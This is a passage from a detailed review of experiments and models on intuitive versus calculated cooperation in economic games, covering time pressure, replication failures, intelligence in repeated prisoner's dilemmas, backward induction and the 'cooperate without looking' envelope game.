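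With a ten-second limit, hurrying changed nothing in either game. With a five-second limit, it lowered cooperation in the maintenance game only. The averages in tokens, calculated from the published means and differences, were:

| | Within 5 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the pot | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Left in the pot | 5.84 | 6.43 |

In the maintenance game, people who waited left about six percentage points more in the pot (*p* = 0.009), as the self-control account predicts. One explanation is that tokens within reach are tempting and people need time to think of the others. The games also drew attention to different payoffs. Players of the ordinary game understood the group's interest far better than their own, but in the maintenance game about as many could identify the best choice for themselves (62%) as for the group (60%). Players also considered it more acceptable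 to take everything than to give nothing.

The ordinary game showed weak evidence of the opposite pattern. Under the five-second limit, only 0.8% of players gave nothing, compared with 4.8% of those who waited, although average contributions were the same. This fits the social heuristics hypothesis, but Isler and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and the experiment with the ten-second limit did not show the difference. Even the contrast between the two games was only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

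### Uncertain payoffs

In everyday dilemmas, people often do not know exactly what cooperation will bring. In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022), 112 students in Portugal played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma about preventing losses, changing partners every ten rounds. If both players invested in prevention, each lost 45 points. If only one invested, that player lost 65 and the other lost 40. If neither invested, each lost 52. In the uncertain version, the losses were random but had the same averages.

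Time pressure roughly doubled the odds of investing in the first 50 rounds (*p* = 0.04) and had no effect in the last 50. Costa and colleagues had expected an effect only in the early rounds. Uncertainty did not significantly change the effect of time pressure. However, each of the four conditions had only 28 students, and the effect of time pressure was not significant over all 100 rounds.

More investment did not necessarily help the pair, either, because an intuitive habit of investing helps in this game only if both players have it. When one player invested alone, the two together lost 105 points, one more than if neither had invested. If players chose independently, raising the share who invest from 28% to 39%, roughly the range in this experiment, would reduce a pair's loss by about one point out of 103 per round.

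### The false-positive challenge

With so many possible conditions, some will appear to matter just by chance. If a time limit has no effect on anyone and a researcher runs ten independent tests in different subgroups, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, for example, found their link between perspective taking and quick generosity in an analysis they added after their registered one.

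Comparisons between subgroups also need very large samples. Suppose hurrying raises contributions by *δ* percentage points more in one group than in another, and the first group makes up a share *q* of the sample. With the same standard deviation of 40 points as before, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

*N* = 4 × (2.8 × 40/*δ*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))

participants. For a difference of ten points between two equally large groups, this comes to about 2,000 people. If newcomers are only 15% of the sample, it comes to about 3,900. With the 395 people in Rand and Kraft-Todd's ordinary game, the difference between newcomers and others would have to be about 32 points. Small studies like this one can therefore only produce significant results that are enormous, and many of those will be exaggerated or false.

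In *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality*, Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik (2025) had a representative sample of 1,390 Norwegians decide how much money to share with another person, some of them under time pressure. The researchers gave only some participants experience with economic games, so experience could not simply reflect what kind of person someone was. This experience did not change the effect of time pressure. An earlier version, *Intuitive Prosociality*, also reports no overall effect of time pressure among inexperienced participants.

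The researchers then examined several other possible sources of variation, treating parts of their sample as separate experiments in a pooled analysis. If time pressure has no effect in any subgroup, every *p*-value is equally likely, and about 5% of tests will be significant by chance. Kvarven and colleagues found that about 5% of the tests were significant and that the variation between subgroups was negligible. They conclude that earlier findings of intuitive generosity were probably false positives, not real effects limited to certain people. Strømland and Torsvik had themselves argued in 2016 that understanding the payoffs explained the conflicting results.

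The Norwegian experiment used a dictator game, which limits what it can show about cooperation. The recipient makes no choice, so a habit of doing one's share when others do theirs may never be triggered. Dividing a fixed sum also leaves the joint payoff unchanged. Fromell and colleagues had already found that intuition has almost no average effect on such giving, so someone who believes in intuitive cooperation could accept the Norwegian result and still expect a different one in a public goods game. Participants' experience within one study may also be too brief to undo a habit from daily life.

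The statistical argument applies to cooperation better than the result itself does. Most of the conditions proposed for cooperation also rest on small subgroups or barely significant differences. The two with the largest follow-up, being new to such games and understanding the payoffs, did not hold up in the 21-laboratory replication, which did use a public goods game.

Everett and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because they registered their plan in advance and found a large effect in the whole sample rather than in one subgroup. Repeating the study with the same training and time limits, but with payments that depend on what people choose, would show whether the effect is real.

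## Games that reward or punish looking ahead

Most of the experiments so far used one-shot dilemmas, where a player who works out the payoffs finds that keeping the money earns the most. In a repeated game, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate, but can see it only by looking past the current round. In other games, two players who reason carefully about each other's next move can both end up with less than two players who don't.

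The 2016 pooled analysis found no significant effect of deliberation on strategic cooperation, though few of its experiments tested this. Economists have learned more by comparing how people with different reasoning ability play dozens of repeated games.

### The threat of ending cooperation

A player who uses the "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. Against such a partner, steady cooperation earns at least as much as defecting if the chance of another round, *w*, is at least *c*/*b*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, this threshold is one in four, because cooperating earns 3/(1 − *w*) on average and defecting earns 4 once.

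The chance of another round is the same after round 50 as after round 1, so a player who had good reason to cooperate at the start never gains a reason to stop. The threat of defection is also believable, because once both players are defecting, one who goes back to cooperating alone loses 1 and gains nothing in return.

Cooperating still loses money against a partner who always defects, so a player has to guess how a new partner will play. The table shows expected payoffs for the whole game. A player who always defects earns nothing against another defector.

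| Chance of another round | Grim trigger against grim trigger | Always defecting against grim trigger | Grim trigger against a defector | Share of grim-trigger partners that makes cooperating worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 12 | 4 | −1 | more than 1 in 9 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 | −1 | more than 1 in 3 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 | −1 | all of them, just to break even |

A selfish player therefore has to work out whether future gains are worth more than today's, and whether enough other players have concluded that they are.

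### Players grouped by intelligence

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested whether people who reason better are more likely to reach the cooperative outcome. Students at the University of Warwick first took a test that involved completing abstract patterns. On a later day, the researchers put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling anyone how they had formed the groups. For 45 minutes, the students played one repeated prisoner's dilemma after another, each with a new partner. In each round, the players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12.

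Cheating in this game brings 2 extra points once and can cost 23 points in every later round. For payoffs like these, the condition for sustaining cooperation is

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, *R* the payoff from cooperating together and *P* the payoff from defecting together. Here that is 2/25, so a chance of 8% would be enough. The actual chance of another round was 75% in the main version and 50% in another.

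Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games. In the main version, cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% among high scorers and stayed at about 40% among low scorers. These are the researchers' estimates for the last five games:

| Chance of another round | Test scores | Players who always defected | Points per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | high | 4% | 46.3 |
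| 3/4 | low | 44% | 33.0 |
| 1/2 | high | 60% | 30.1 |
| 1/2 | low | 77% | 27.3 |

In the top row, a pair of high scorers earned about 93 of a possible 96 points per round, compared with 66 for a pair of low scorers. High scorers also played faster, so they had more practice by the end. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds, the gap was smaller but still large, at 39.9 points for high scorers and 33.6 for low scorers.

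When games were shorter, most high scorers defected too, except in one session, so they were not simply nicer people. A 50% chance of another round was still enough to sustain cooperation in theory. But by the calculation in the previous table, a player would have needed to expect 38% of partners to cooperate to justify cooperating, compared with 16% in the longer games.

### Where cooperation broke down

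In the longer games, low scorers more often defected straight after a round in which both players had cooperated. With a 75% chance of another round, a game has three more rounds on average. A player who defects gains 2 points immediately but loses about 69 over those later rounds if the partner never forgives. Proto and colleagues treat such defections as errors and compare them to "goal neglect", in which people can state the rule they should follow but fail to act on it.

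Such defections made up only 2.5% of choices after mutual cooperation, but small differences in this rate compound over repeated rounds. If each player has a 2% chance of defecting after a cooperative round, a pair that starts out cooperating has an 89% chance of still doing so in the fourth round. With an 8% chance of defecting, that falls to 61%. Players who have just lost a cooperative partner may also trust the next one less.

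If low scorers have trouble weighing a small gain now against larger losses later, intelligence should matter less in games without that conflict. The researchers tested this with three other repeated games.

In the stag hunt, two players who both choose "stag" earn 48 each, while a player who chooses "hare" always earns 25. A player who switches to hare while their partner chooses stag loses money immediately, so players don't need to think ahead to see that switching is a bad idea. Both groups soon settled on stag and kept choosing it.

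In the battle of the sexes, the players have to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each of which pays 48 to one player and 25 to the other. If they fail, both earn nothing. They can share the gains fairly by taking turns. High scorers took turns more often than low scorers, but the two groups coordinated about equally often and earned about the same.

The third game added a compromise that gave both players 48, but a player could get 52 by breaking it. This restored the conflict between immediate and future payoffs, and high scorers again did better.

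Decision times suggest that the high scorers did not keep recalculating. In their sessions, cooperating took clearly less time than defecting, and Proto and colleagues conclude that cooperation had become the "default mode". Players who had reasoned their way to cooperation, or learned it by trial and error, may then have cooperated out of habit. Quick cooperation could also just reflect a strong preference for the more profitable choice, as Krajbich and colleagues found in one-shot games.

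The comparison shows that groups of people who are good at solving problems can earn far more together in a repeated dilemma, though they start out no more cooperative than others. However, the researchers could not assign intelligence at random, and a high score does not show that someone deliberated about a particular move.

### Mixed groups

People rarely deal only with others of similar ability. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) reran the longer prisoner's dilemma with 214 participants in Heidelberg. About half played in separate groups of high and low scorers, as before, and the rest played in mixed groups.

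In the first 20 games, groups of high scorers earned 2.5 points per round more than mixed groups, and groups of low scorers earned 5.6 points less. Separating the two therefore lowered average earnings by about 1.5 points per player per round. Mixing helped low scorers, but high scorers would have earned more among themselves.

The researchers also estimated which strategy each player was using and how often the player departed from it. They distinguished two kinds of error. In one, a player loses track of what the strategy requires, for example by forgetting that the partner has just defected. In the other, the player knows what to do but picks the wrong move.

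| | High scorers, separate | High scorers, mixed | Low scorers, mixed | Low scorers, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the wrong move | 2.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Lost track of the strategy | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Behaviour best fits always defecting | 6% | 8% | 13% | 29% |

Low scorers made fewer wrong moves in mixed groups and defected less. High scorers became harsher in these groups and were less likely to cooperate after a round in which only their partner had defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with an evolutionary model in which errors make harsh strategies more profitable. In the extreme case, a partner who errs half the time is equally likely to cooperate whatever the other player does, so the other player gains nothing by cooperating.

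In a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, players became more forgiving when the computer sometimes changed a player's move. People react differently when they know that an error was not their partner's fault. Punishing a partner for the computer's mistake cannot make the partner more careful.

Telling players about each other's intelligence can also harm cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that it reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players had less trust in partners with lower scores.

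### Lapses or gambles

A player who defects after mutual cooperation may be trying to guess the last round. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, found signs of this by replacing the human partner with a computer. They told participants that the computer would play grim trigger and explained what that meant, so nobody had to guess what the partner would do. Two cooperators received 75 points each, and two defectors received 30 each. If only one player defected, the defector received 120 and the cooperator 15. The condition for cooperating is therefore *w* ≥ (120 − 75)/(120 − 30), or one half.

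Depending on the sample, only 1 to 3% of people made the best choice every time, and 3 to 8% did so about 95% of the time or more. Between 40 and 54% went back to cooperating at least once after they had defected. By then the computer was certain to defect for the rest of the game, so they gave up 15 points each time they cooperated.

Many people also cooperated at first and defected later, apparently because they thought the game was about to end. They did this more often as they gained experience. But the chance of another round stayed the same throughout each game, so defecting was no better a bet in the eighth round than in the first.

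People who did well on a test of reflective thinking earned more and made fewer pointless attempts to restore cooperation. They also appeared to defect more often after mutual cooperation, betting that the game was about to end. Duffy and colleagues therefore question whether such defection is the lapse that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos take it to be.

The payoffs may explain part of the disagreement. In the computer experiment, a player gained 45 points by guessing the last round correctly and lost 45 for each further round without cooperation. In the Warwick and Heidelberg experiments, a correct guess gained only 2 points and a wrong one lost 23 in each later round. Few people would calculate that this was a good bet, so defections there seem more likely to be lapses of attention. With human partners, either kind of defection also costs the other player money.

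### Reading a partner's intentions

The best choice in a game depends on the partner as well as on one's own payoffs. Psychologists call the ability to judge other people's thoughts and feelings "theory of mind". Ridinger and McBride measured this ability in *Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation* (2017, final version published 2025) by showing people 36 photographs of actors' eyes and asking what each actor was thinking or feeling.

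The participants played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for money. Two cooperators received $6 each, and two defectors received $3 each. If only one player defected, the defector received $8 and the cooperator $1. In one version, both players chose at the same time. Defecting then earned a player $2 more whatever the partner did, so correctly guessing the partner's choice didn't change a selfish player's best choice.

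In the other version, the second player saw the first player's choice before deciding. Suppose 60% of second players return cooperation, and 10% cooperate even after a defection. A first player who cooperates can expect 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = $4.00, and one who defects can expect 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = $3.50. A selfish first player should therefore cooperate, but will know this only by correctly judging how second players respond. With these payoffs, a first player can expect to earn more by cooperating if it raises the chance that the partner cooperates by more than 40 percentage points.

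Ridinger and McBride found, as their model predicted, that people with better theory of mind cooperated more often in the version with turns than in the version where both players chose at once. These people had more accurate expectations of others, but no greater built-in wish to cooperate. They also earned more, because they cooperated with people who would cooperate in return and defected against those who would not. This required that many people in the group be willing to return cooperation and that the game give players some way to use their insight.

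The same ability can help the individual at the group's expense. DeAngelo and McCannon (2017), in *Theory of Mind predicts cooperative behavior*, used the same kind of test and found that people who scored higher cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma and earned more.

Results from models conflict in a similar way. In the simulations in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), cooperation emerges when players infer what others want and cooperate with those who seem to be like themselves. In the model in *Minds and cooperation* (Wu, 2025), the population contains defectors and people who return cooperation. Cooperation survives there if first movers assume that their partners would act as they would, but breaks down if they realise that partners differ, so the less accurate assumption is better for the group.

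### Reasoning back from the end

In the repeated games above, nobody knew which round would be the last. Suppose instead that two players with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, cooperating can't earn any later cooperation, so both should defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it continues back to round one. Two players who follow it earn nothing, while two who never thought of it could earn 30 each by cooperating in every round.

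The argument requires each player to be certain that the other will follow it too. Suppose instead that a partner has some chance *q* of playing tit for tat and otherwise always defects. A player who starts by cooperating, then copies the partner until a final defection in round ten, earns 31 against tit for tat and −1 against a defector. Always defecting earns 4 and 0. Cooperating at first is better if

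31*q* − (1 − *q*) > 4*q*,

which means that *q* only has to be greater than 1 in 28. A small doubt about the partner's logic is enough to make cooperating the selfish choice for most of the game.

*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and others in which pairs of people played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Pairs with higher average cognitive ability cooperated more, but a person's own ability did not predict how often that person cooperated. If intelligent people followed backward induction strictly, they should cooperate less in such games.

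The centipede game makes the conflict sharper. Players A and B take turns to stop the game or pass, and each pass doubles the total. Here is a version with four moves:

| Who stops | A gets | B gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at move 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B, at move 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| A, at move 3 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| B, at move 4 | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Nobody | 64 | 16 | 80 |

At move 4, B gets 32 by stopping and 16 by passing, so B stops. A can foresee this at move 3 and stops there to get 16 instead of 8. B therefore stops at move 2 to get 8 instead of 4, and A stops at move 1 to get 4 instead of 2. The players get a total of 5, although they would have got 80 if both had passed at every move.

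Again, a small doubt is enough to defeat this reasoning. If B passes at move 2 with probability *q*, then A can pass at move 1, planning to stop at move 3, and earn 16*q* + 2(1 − *q*) on average. This is more than 4 if *q* is greater than one in seven.

### The traveller's dilemma

In 1994 the economist Kaushik Basu described a game with a similar trap, but in which each player moves only once. An airline loses identical souvenirs belonging to two travellers. It asks each traveller separately to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and pays both the lower claim. If the claims differ, it adds $2 to the lower claimant's payment and takes $2 from the other's.

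If both travellers claim $100, both receive $100. But a traveller who expects the other to claim $100 can claim $99 and receive $101. If both think of this, each does better by claiming $98, and so on down to $2. A claim of $2 by both is the only outcome where neither can gain by changing their own claim, so two perfectly logical travellers receive $2 each.

The bonus and the penalty cancel out, so the two players together always receive twice the lower claim. With a $2 bonus, a player who undercuts a partner by $1 gains $1, and the partner loses $3. The size of the bonus doesn't directly affect the joint payoff, and any bonus of at least $2 leads to the same equilibrium.

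It does affect what a sensible person should claim against an unpredictable partner. Suppose the partner is equally likely to make any claim, and let the bonus be *R*. Raising a claim from *x* to *x* + 1 gains a dollar if the partner's claim is higher than *x* + 1, which is true of 99 − *x* claims. It loses *R* if the partner claims exactly *x*, and *R* − 1 if the partner claims *x* + 1. Raising the claim is therefore worthwhile as long as

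99 − *x* > 2*R* − 1, or *x* < 100 − 2*R*.

With a bonus of $2, the best claim is 96 or 97, which earns about $49 on average, while the equilibrium claim of 2 earns about $4. The best claim falls to 80 or 81 with a bonus of $10, and to 2 with a bonus of $50.

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt tested the effect of the bonus in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999). Students claimed between 80 and 200 cents, with bonuses ranging from 5 to 80 cents. The equilibrium was 80 cents for every bonus. With the largest bonuses, claims fell close to 80 as players gained experience, but with the smallest they stayed close to 200. Two players who both claim 200 cents receive $4.00 together, compared with $1.60 at the equilibrium.

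Players following a fixed rule such as "claim the maximum" would have made high claims at every bonus, and players using strict equilibrium reasoning would have made low ones. Capra and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, and expect others to do the same. When being undercut costs little, a few mistakes are enough to make high claims worthwhile.

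### Chess players and the centipede

Most people in centipede experiments pass at first. They may not have worked backwards through the game, or they may have done so and still expected their partner to pass. Palacios-Huerta and Volij tried to separate these explanations in *Field Centipedes* (2009) by recruiting chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead. At chess tournaments, 69% of first movers stopped at once, including every grandmaster who moved first.

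Chess players and students then played the game in the laboratory. When students played each other, only about 3% of games ended at the first move. When a student moved first against a chess player, about 30% did. The students' skill at logic was the same in both cases, so the change must have come from what they expected their partners to do. Chess players adjusted too, stopping at the first move about half as often against students as against each other.

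In *Checkmate* (2011), by contrast, Levitt, List and Sadoff found that fewer than 4% of their chess players stopped at the first move. The players also played Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can force a win, because the opponent has to leave it between 91 and 99, within one move of 100. The same is true of 80, 70 and every earlier multiple of ten, so the second player can always win.

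Many of the chess players worked out the winning moves in the race game, but doing well in it did not predict whether they stopped early in the centipede game. Those moves work against any opponent, whereas stopping at once in the centipede game is best only against a partner who is likely to stop too. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of whether people can reason backwards.

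Neither study shows why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Perhaps those in the first study treated the game as a puzzle with a correct answer and expected other chess players to do the same. Even then, stopping may not have been the most profitable choice. In that study, 31% of first movers passed. If the same share of second movers had passed, a first mover who passed at move 1 of the four-move game above would have earned 6.3 on average, compared with 4 for stopping.

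A 2009 study by Burks and others, summarised by Proto and colleagues, also suggests that good reasoners depart from the equilibrium when they expect to gain by it. In a strictly competitive counting game, more intelligent people played closer to what theory predicts. In a trust game, where the equilibrium is to send nothing, they sent more money to their partners. When they moved second, they returned more to generous partners and less to mean ones.

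People can also do well without reasoning all the way to the end. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) simulated a population playing the centipede game. Players who reasoned only a limited number of steps flourished, as long as they sometimes made mistakes and later payoffs were tempting enough. They also evolved a bias towards optimism.

Self-interest cannot explain some choices, whatever the player expects the partner to do. In the traveller's dilemma, a claim of 99 earns at least as much as a claim of 100 whatever the partner claims, and sometimes more. In the centipede game, B gives up 16 by passing at the last move, when A has no choices left. Someone who claims 100 or passes at the last move has misunderstood the game, cares about the partner's payoff, or is following a rule. But a selfish player who calculates very well may claim 97, or pass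 early in the centipede game and stop near the end.

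## When others can see whether you calculate

In most of the games so far, players could see what others chose but not how they reached the choice, whereas in daily life people often notice how others decide. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has, even if both end up reading it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, use this example to introduce a benefit of not calculating that anonymous experiments cannot detect. People who help without checking how demanding a favour is may win more trust, and that trust may benefit them more than refusing the demanding favours would.

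Strategic ignorance means avoiding information on purpose, even when it is free. Bear and Rand's players skip deliberation because it directly reduces their payoff. Here looking is free, and players avoid it because of how a partner will react. Jagau and van Veelen (2016) also allow for this possibility in their wider model.

### The envelope game

The game has two players, a helper and a partner. Each round has four steps:

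1. The helper receives a closed envelope. It states how much the helper would earn by defecting this time, which is a low amount with probability *p* and a high amount otherwise.
2. The helper opens the envelope or leaves it closed.
3. The helper cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen both decisions, ends the relationship or continues. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

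Suppose that the temptation is low in 80% of rounds and that *w* is 75%, so a relationship that the partner never ends lasts four rounds on average. The payoffs in each round are:

| | Helper earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Helper cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Helper defects, low temptation | 2 | −5 |
| Helper defects, high temptation | 8 | −5 |

If a helper cooperates only when the temptation is low, the partner averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 per round, which is worse than having no helper. Hoffman and colleagues set up the game this way because a partner who still benefited despite occasional defections would have no reason to mind the helper looking at the temptation.

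The helper's total earnings depend on what makes the partner leave:

| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if the helper looks | Partner leaves only after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Never look, always cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Look, always cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| Look, cooperate only if the temptation is low | 2.4 | 6 |
| Always defect | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the partner leaves over looking, the helper does best by never looking and always cooperating. In general, this pair of strategies is stable when

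*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

The left side multiplies *a*, the helper's earnings from one round of cooperation, by 1/(1 − *w*), the average number of rounds, to give the value of the whole relationship to the helper. On the right, *L* and *H* are the helper's earnings from defecting when the temptation is low and when it is high, and the sum is what the helper can expect to earn by defecting once without opening the envelope. In the example, the relationship is worth 4 and defecting without looking is worth 3.2.

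The average temptation matters because a helper who looks will lose the relationship anyway. If the partner doesn't mind looking, the helper can wait for a round with a high temptation and defect then. Cooperation then survives only if *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least *H*, but here it is 4 and *H* is 8. With these payoffs, cooperation depends on the envelope staying closed whenever the chance of another round is between about 69% and 87.5%. Above that range, even a helper who knows the temptation is high does better by cooperating. This may be why people don't mind a business partner who calculates, as long as the partnership is worth far more than any single deal.

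Hoffman and colleagues argue that partners have reason to keep watching even when helpers don't look, because there is still a small chance of meeting one who does. They also simulated populations whose members learn by copying successful behaviour. In some populations, helpers came to cooperate without looking, and partners were a mixture of those who left if the helper looked and those who left only after a defection. In the example, at least five in nine partners must leave when a helper looks, or helpers would earn more by looking. In other populations, helpers always defected and partners nearly always left, which is stable whatever the payoffs.

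Hoffman and colleagues offer this as a second explanation of intuitive cooperation, alongside the social heuristics hypothesis. If people cooperated by habit only to save effort, they should be just as quick to make any other choice that is usually right. The envelope game implies that they will be especially quick when deciding whether to help, and that others will trust quick helpers more.

In one variation, the envelope contains the probability that the two players will meet again. A helper who never opens it treats strangers like friends, including strangers who can never return the favour. This could also explain why people give in anonymous laboratory games.

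### A single encounter

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, show that the players don't need to meet more than once. In their version, the partner sees whether the helper looked, then stays or leaves before the helper acts. If the partner leaves, both get nothing. If the partner stays, the helper earns more by cooperating than by defecting unless the temptation is high.

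Let *b* be what the partner earns if the helper cooperates, and *d* what the partner earns if the helper defects under a high temptation. The helper cooperates without looking, and the partner stays, when

(*H* − *a*)/(*H* − *L*) ≤ *p* < −*d*/(*b* − *d*).

If *p* is below this range, a helper who hasn't looked would defect, so the partner leaves. If *p* is above it, high temptations are so rare that the partner will accept a helper who looks. With *a* = *b* = 2, *L* = 1, *H* = 4 and *d* = −8, the range runs from two-thirds to four-fifths:

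| Chance of a low temptation | What happens | Helper | Partner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | the partner leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | the helper cooperates without looking | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | the helper looks, and defects if the temptation is high | 2.2 | 1 | 3.2 |

The joint payoff is lower in the last row than in the middle one, even though the helper has less reason to defect there. The partner would prefer a helper who didn't look, but would get 0 instead of 1 by leaving, so a threat to leave isn't believable.

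In the middle row, the helper cooperates in a quarter of encounters even though defecting would have earned 4, giving up 2 each time. Hilbe and colleagues point out that someone who sees only this cooperation will take it for altruism. The model predicts such behaviour mainly where defecting would badly harm the partner and gain the helper little.

### Experiments with an audience

Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro asked people to judge characters who had returned a lost wallet. Participants thought better of characters who returned it without hesitating. But the characters were invented, and people may approve of someone without trusting them with money.

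Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, ran two experiments with economic games. The first measured calculation by whether participants chose to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding, and the second by how long they spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Uncalculating cooperators were trusted more than people who calculated before cooperating, and were in fact more trustworthy.

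The last finding compares two groups of cooperators. It doesn't show that stopping someone from calculating would make them more trustworthy, though a signal only has to distinguish more trustworthy people from less trustworthy ones. Decision times in the second experiment are also ambiguous, as they usually are, because observers may be reacting to a quick helper's keenness rather than to a lack of calculation.

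A much larger replication of Jordan and colleagues' study did not support the result it tested. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published online experiments would replicate. The team then repeated the 12 with the highest market odds of replicating, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the rest, one of which was Jordan and colleagues' study. The replication had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original. The new effect was not statistically significant, and it differed significantly from the original estimate.

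Holzmeister and colleagues tested one central result from each paper, so this failure doesn't refute everything Jordan and colleagues reported. But nobody seems to have confirmed the other results. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

### Suspicion of people who check

Observers may distrust calculation more than they should. In *To know or not to know?*, Capraro and Kuilder (2015) had participants choose between a fair option, which paid each person 20 cents, and a selfish one, which paid the chooser 30 cents and the other person 10. Some saw these amounts from the start. Others knew only that one option was fair and one favoured the chooser, but could ask to see the amounts before choosing. Separate observers earned 20 cents for correctly guessing what a participant had chosen.

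Observers overestimated by 23 percentage points how often people who had asked to see the amounts would choose selfishly. These people chose the fair option slightly more often than people who had seen the amounts from the start, although that difference could be due to chance. The observers' guesses for every other group were about right.

Only about 10% of those who had the choice declined to look, which is too few to show whether others think better of people who don't look. The envelope game would predict that nearly everyone looks here, since the other person couldn't walk away and so there was no penalty for looking.

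The preprint also describes a survey of 213 people. Those who said they usually look into the costs before helping someone gave a little less in a dictator game. The published version, Capraro and Kuilder (2016), describes two experiments, one of which used a dictator game. It reports no difference in altruism between people who looked and people who didn't in either experiment, though observers expected one in both.

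This doesn't directly contradict Jordan and colleagues, who measured whether people repay trust, not whether they share money with someone who has no say. A person might be reliable without being more generous than average. And when only 10 cents is at stake, looking can't reveal the rare, large temptation that makes a calculating partner dangerous.

If the suspicion is often mistaken, though, people who would have cooperated after checking what they would have to give up lose partners, and those partners lose their help.

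### Faked ignorance

The envelope game assumes that nobody can look while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues defend this assumption by listing signs that someone is calculating. People ask questions, take longer to answer, and sometimes blush or stammer. Their pupils also widen and their hearts beat faster.

In the first example, a helper who could peek unnoticed would earn 6 instead of 4 by cooperating until a high temptation came along. The partner would lose 0.5 on average. A partner who expected this would do better to leave after the first round, and a helper who expected the partner to leave then would defect in that round. The helper would then earn 3.2 on average and the partner −5, so their joint payoff would fall from 8 to −1.8.

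With the same payoffs, peeking stops being profitable once partners notice one peek in three, because the helper risks losing the relationship with each one. Imperfect clues such as a pause or an awkward question may therefore be enough to deter it.

It is harder to tell whether helpers have calculated when they already know how much effort a favour will take. A colleague who saw the paper last week and knows that it is four pages long can say yes immediately without revealing that they know this. A quick yes is good evidence of not calculating only when such favours vary a good deal in the effort they take and the helper could not have known the effort in advance.

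### Favours that cost too much

A helper who never looks will sometimes give up more than the partner gains. In the first example, a cooperative round brings the two players a total of 2. When the temptation is high, which happens in one round out of five, defecting would bring them 8 − 5 = 3. By cooperating in those rounds, the helper gives up 7 to make the partner better off by 6.

The two could in principle do better. If the helper looked, defected only when the temptation was high, and compensated the partner for staying, they would earn 8.8 together over four rounds instead of 8. Without compensation, the helper would have 9.6 and the partner −0.8, so a payment of 5 from the helper would leave both with more than the 4 they each get from the closed envelope. The game has no such payments. In life they are possible, but arranging one means discussing what each person gives up for the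 relationship, and Hoffman and colleagues observe that merely suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship.

Refusing to look leaves the pair 0.8 worse off than they would be under a deal they may be unable to make, but 9.8 better off than if the helper always defects, so the trust is worth having, at least for the two of them.

The harm may instead fall on other people. Many societies treat certain trade-offs as taboo, such as putting a price on a life, and distrust anyone who considers them. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people who support a ban on such trade-offs gain trust by doing so, while the harm from the ban falls on everyone. They give laws against euthanasia as an example and call such policies socially suboptimal. That conclusion depends on the taboo being a way to win trust. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that taboo trade-offs meet the model's conditions,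 which are that temptations are large but rare and that defections do serious harm.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model in which people first decide whether to make a sacrifice for a collective project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Patient people are more willing to make the sacrifice and more likely to honour trust later, so contributing is a sign of reliability. Whether this behaviour is stable does not depend on the size of the project's benefit. People would contribute even if the project benefited nobody, as with some sacrifices made to display loyalty, and the group would then gain only what the resulting trust made possible.

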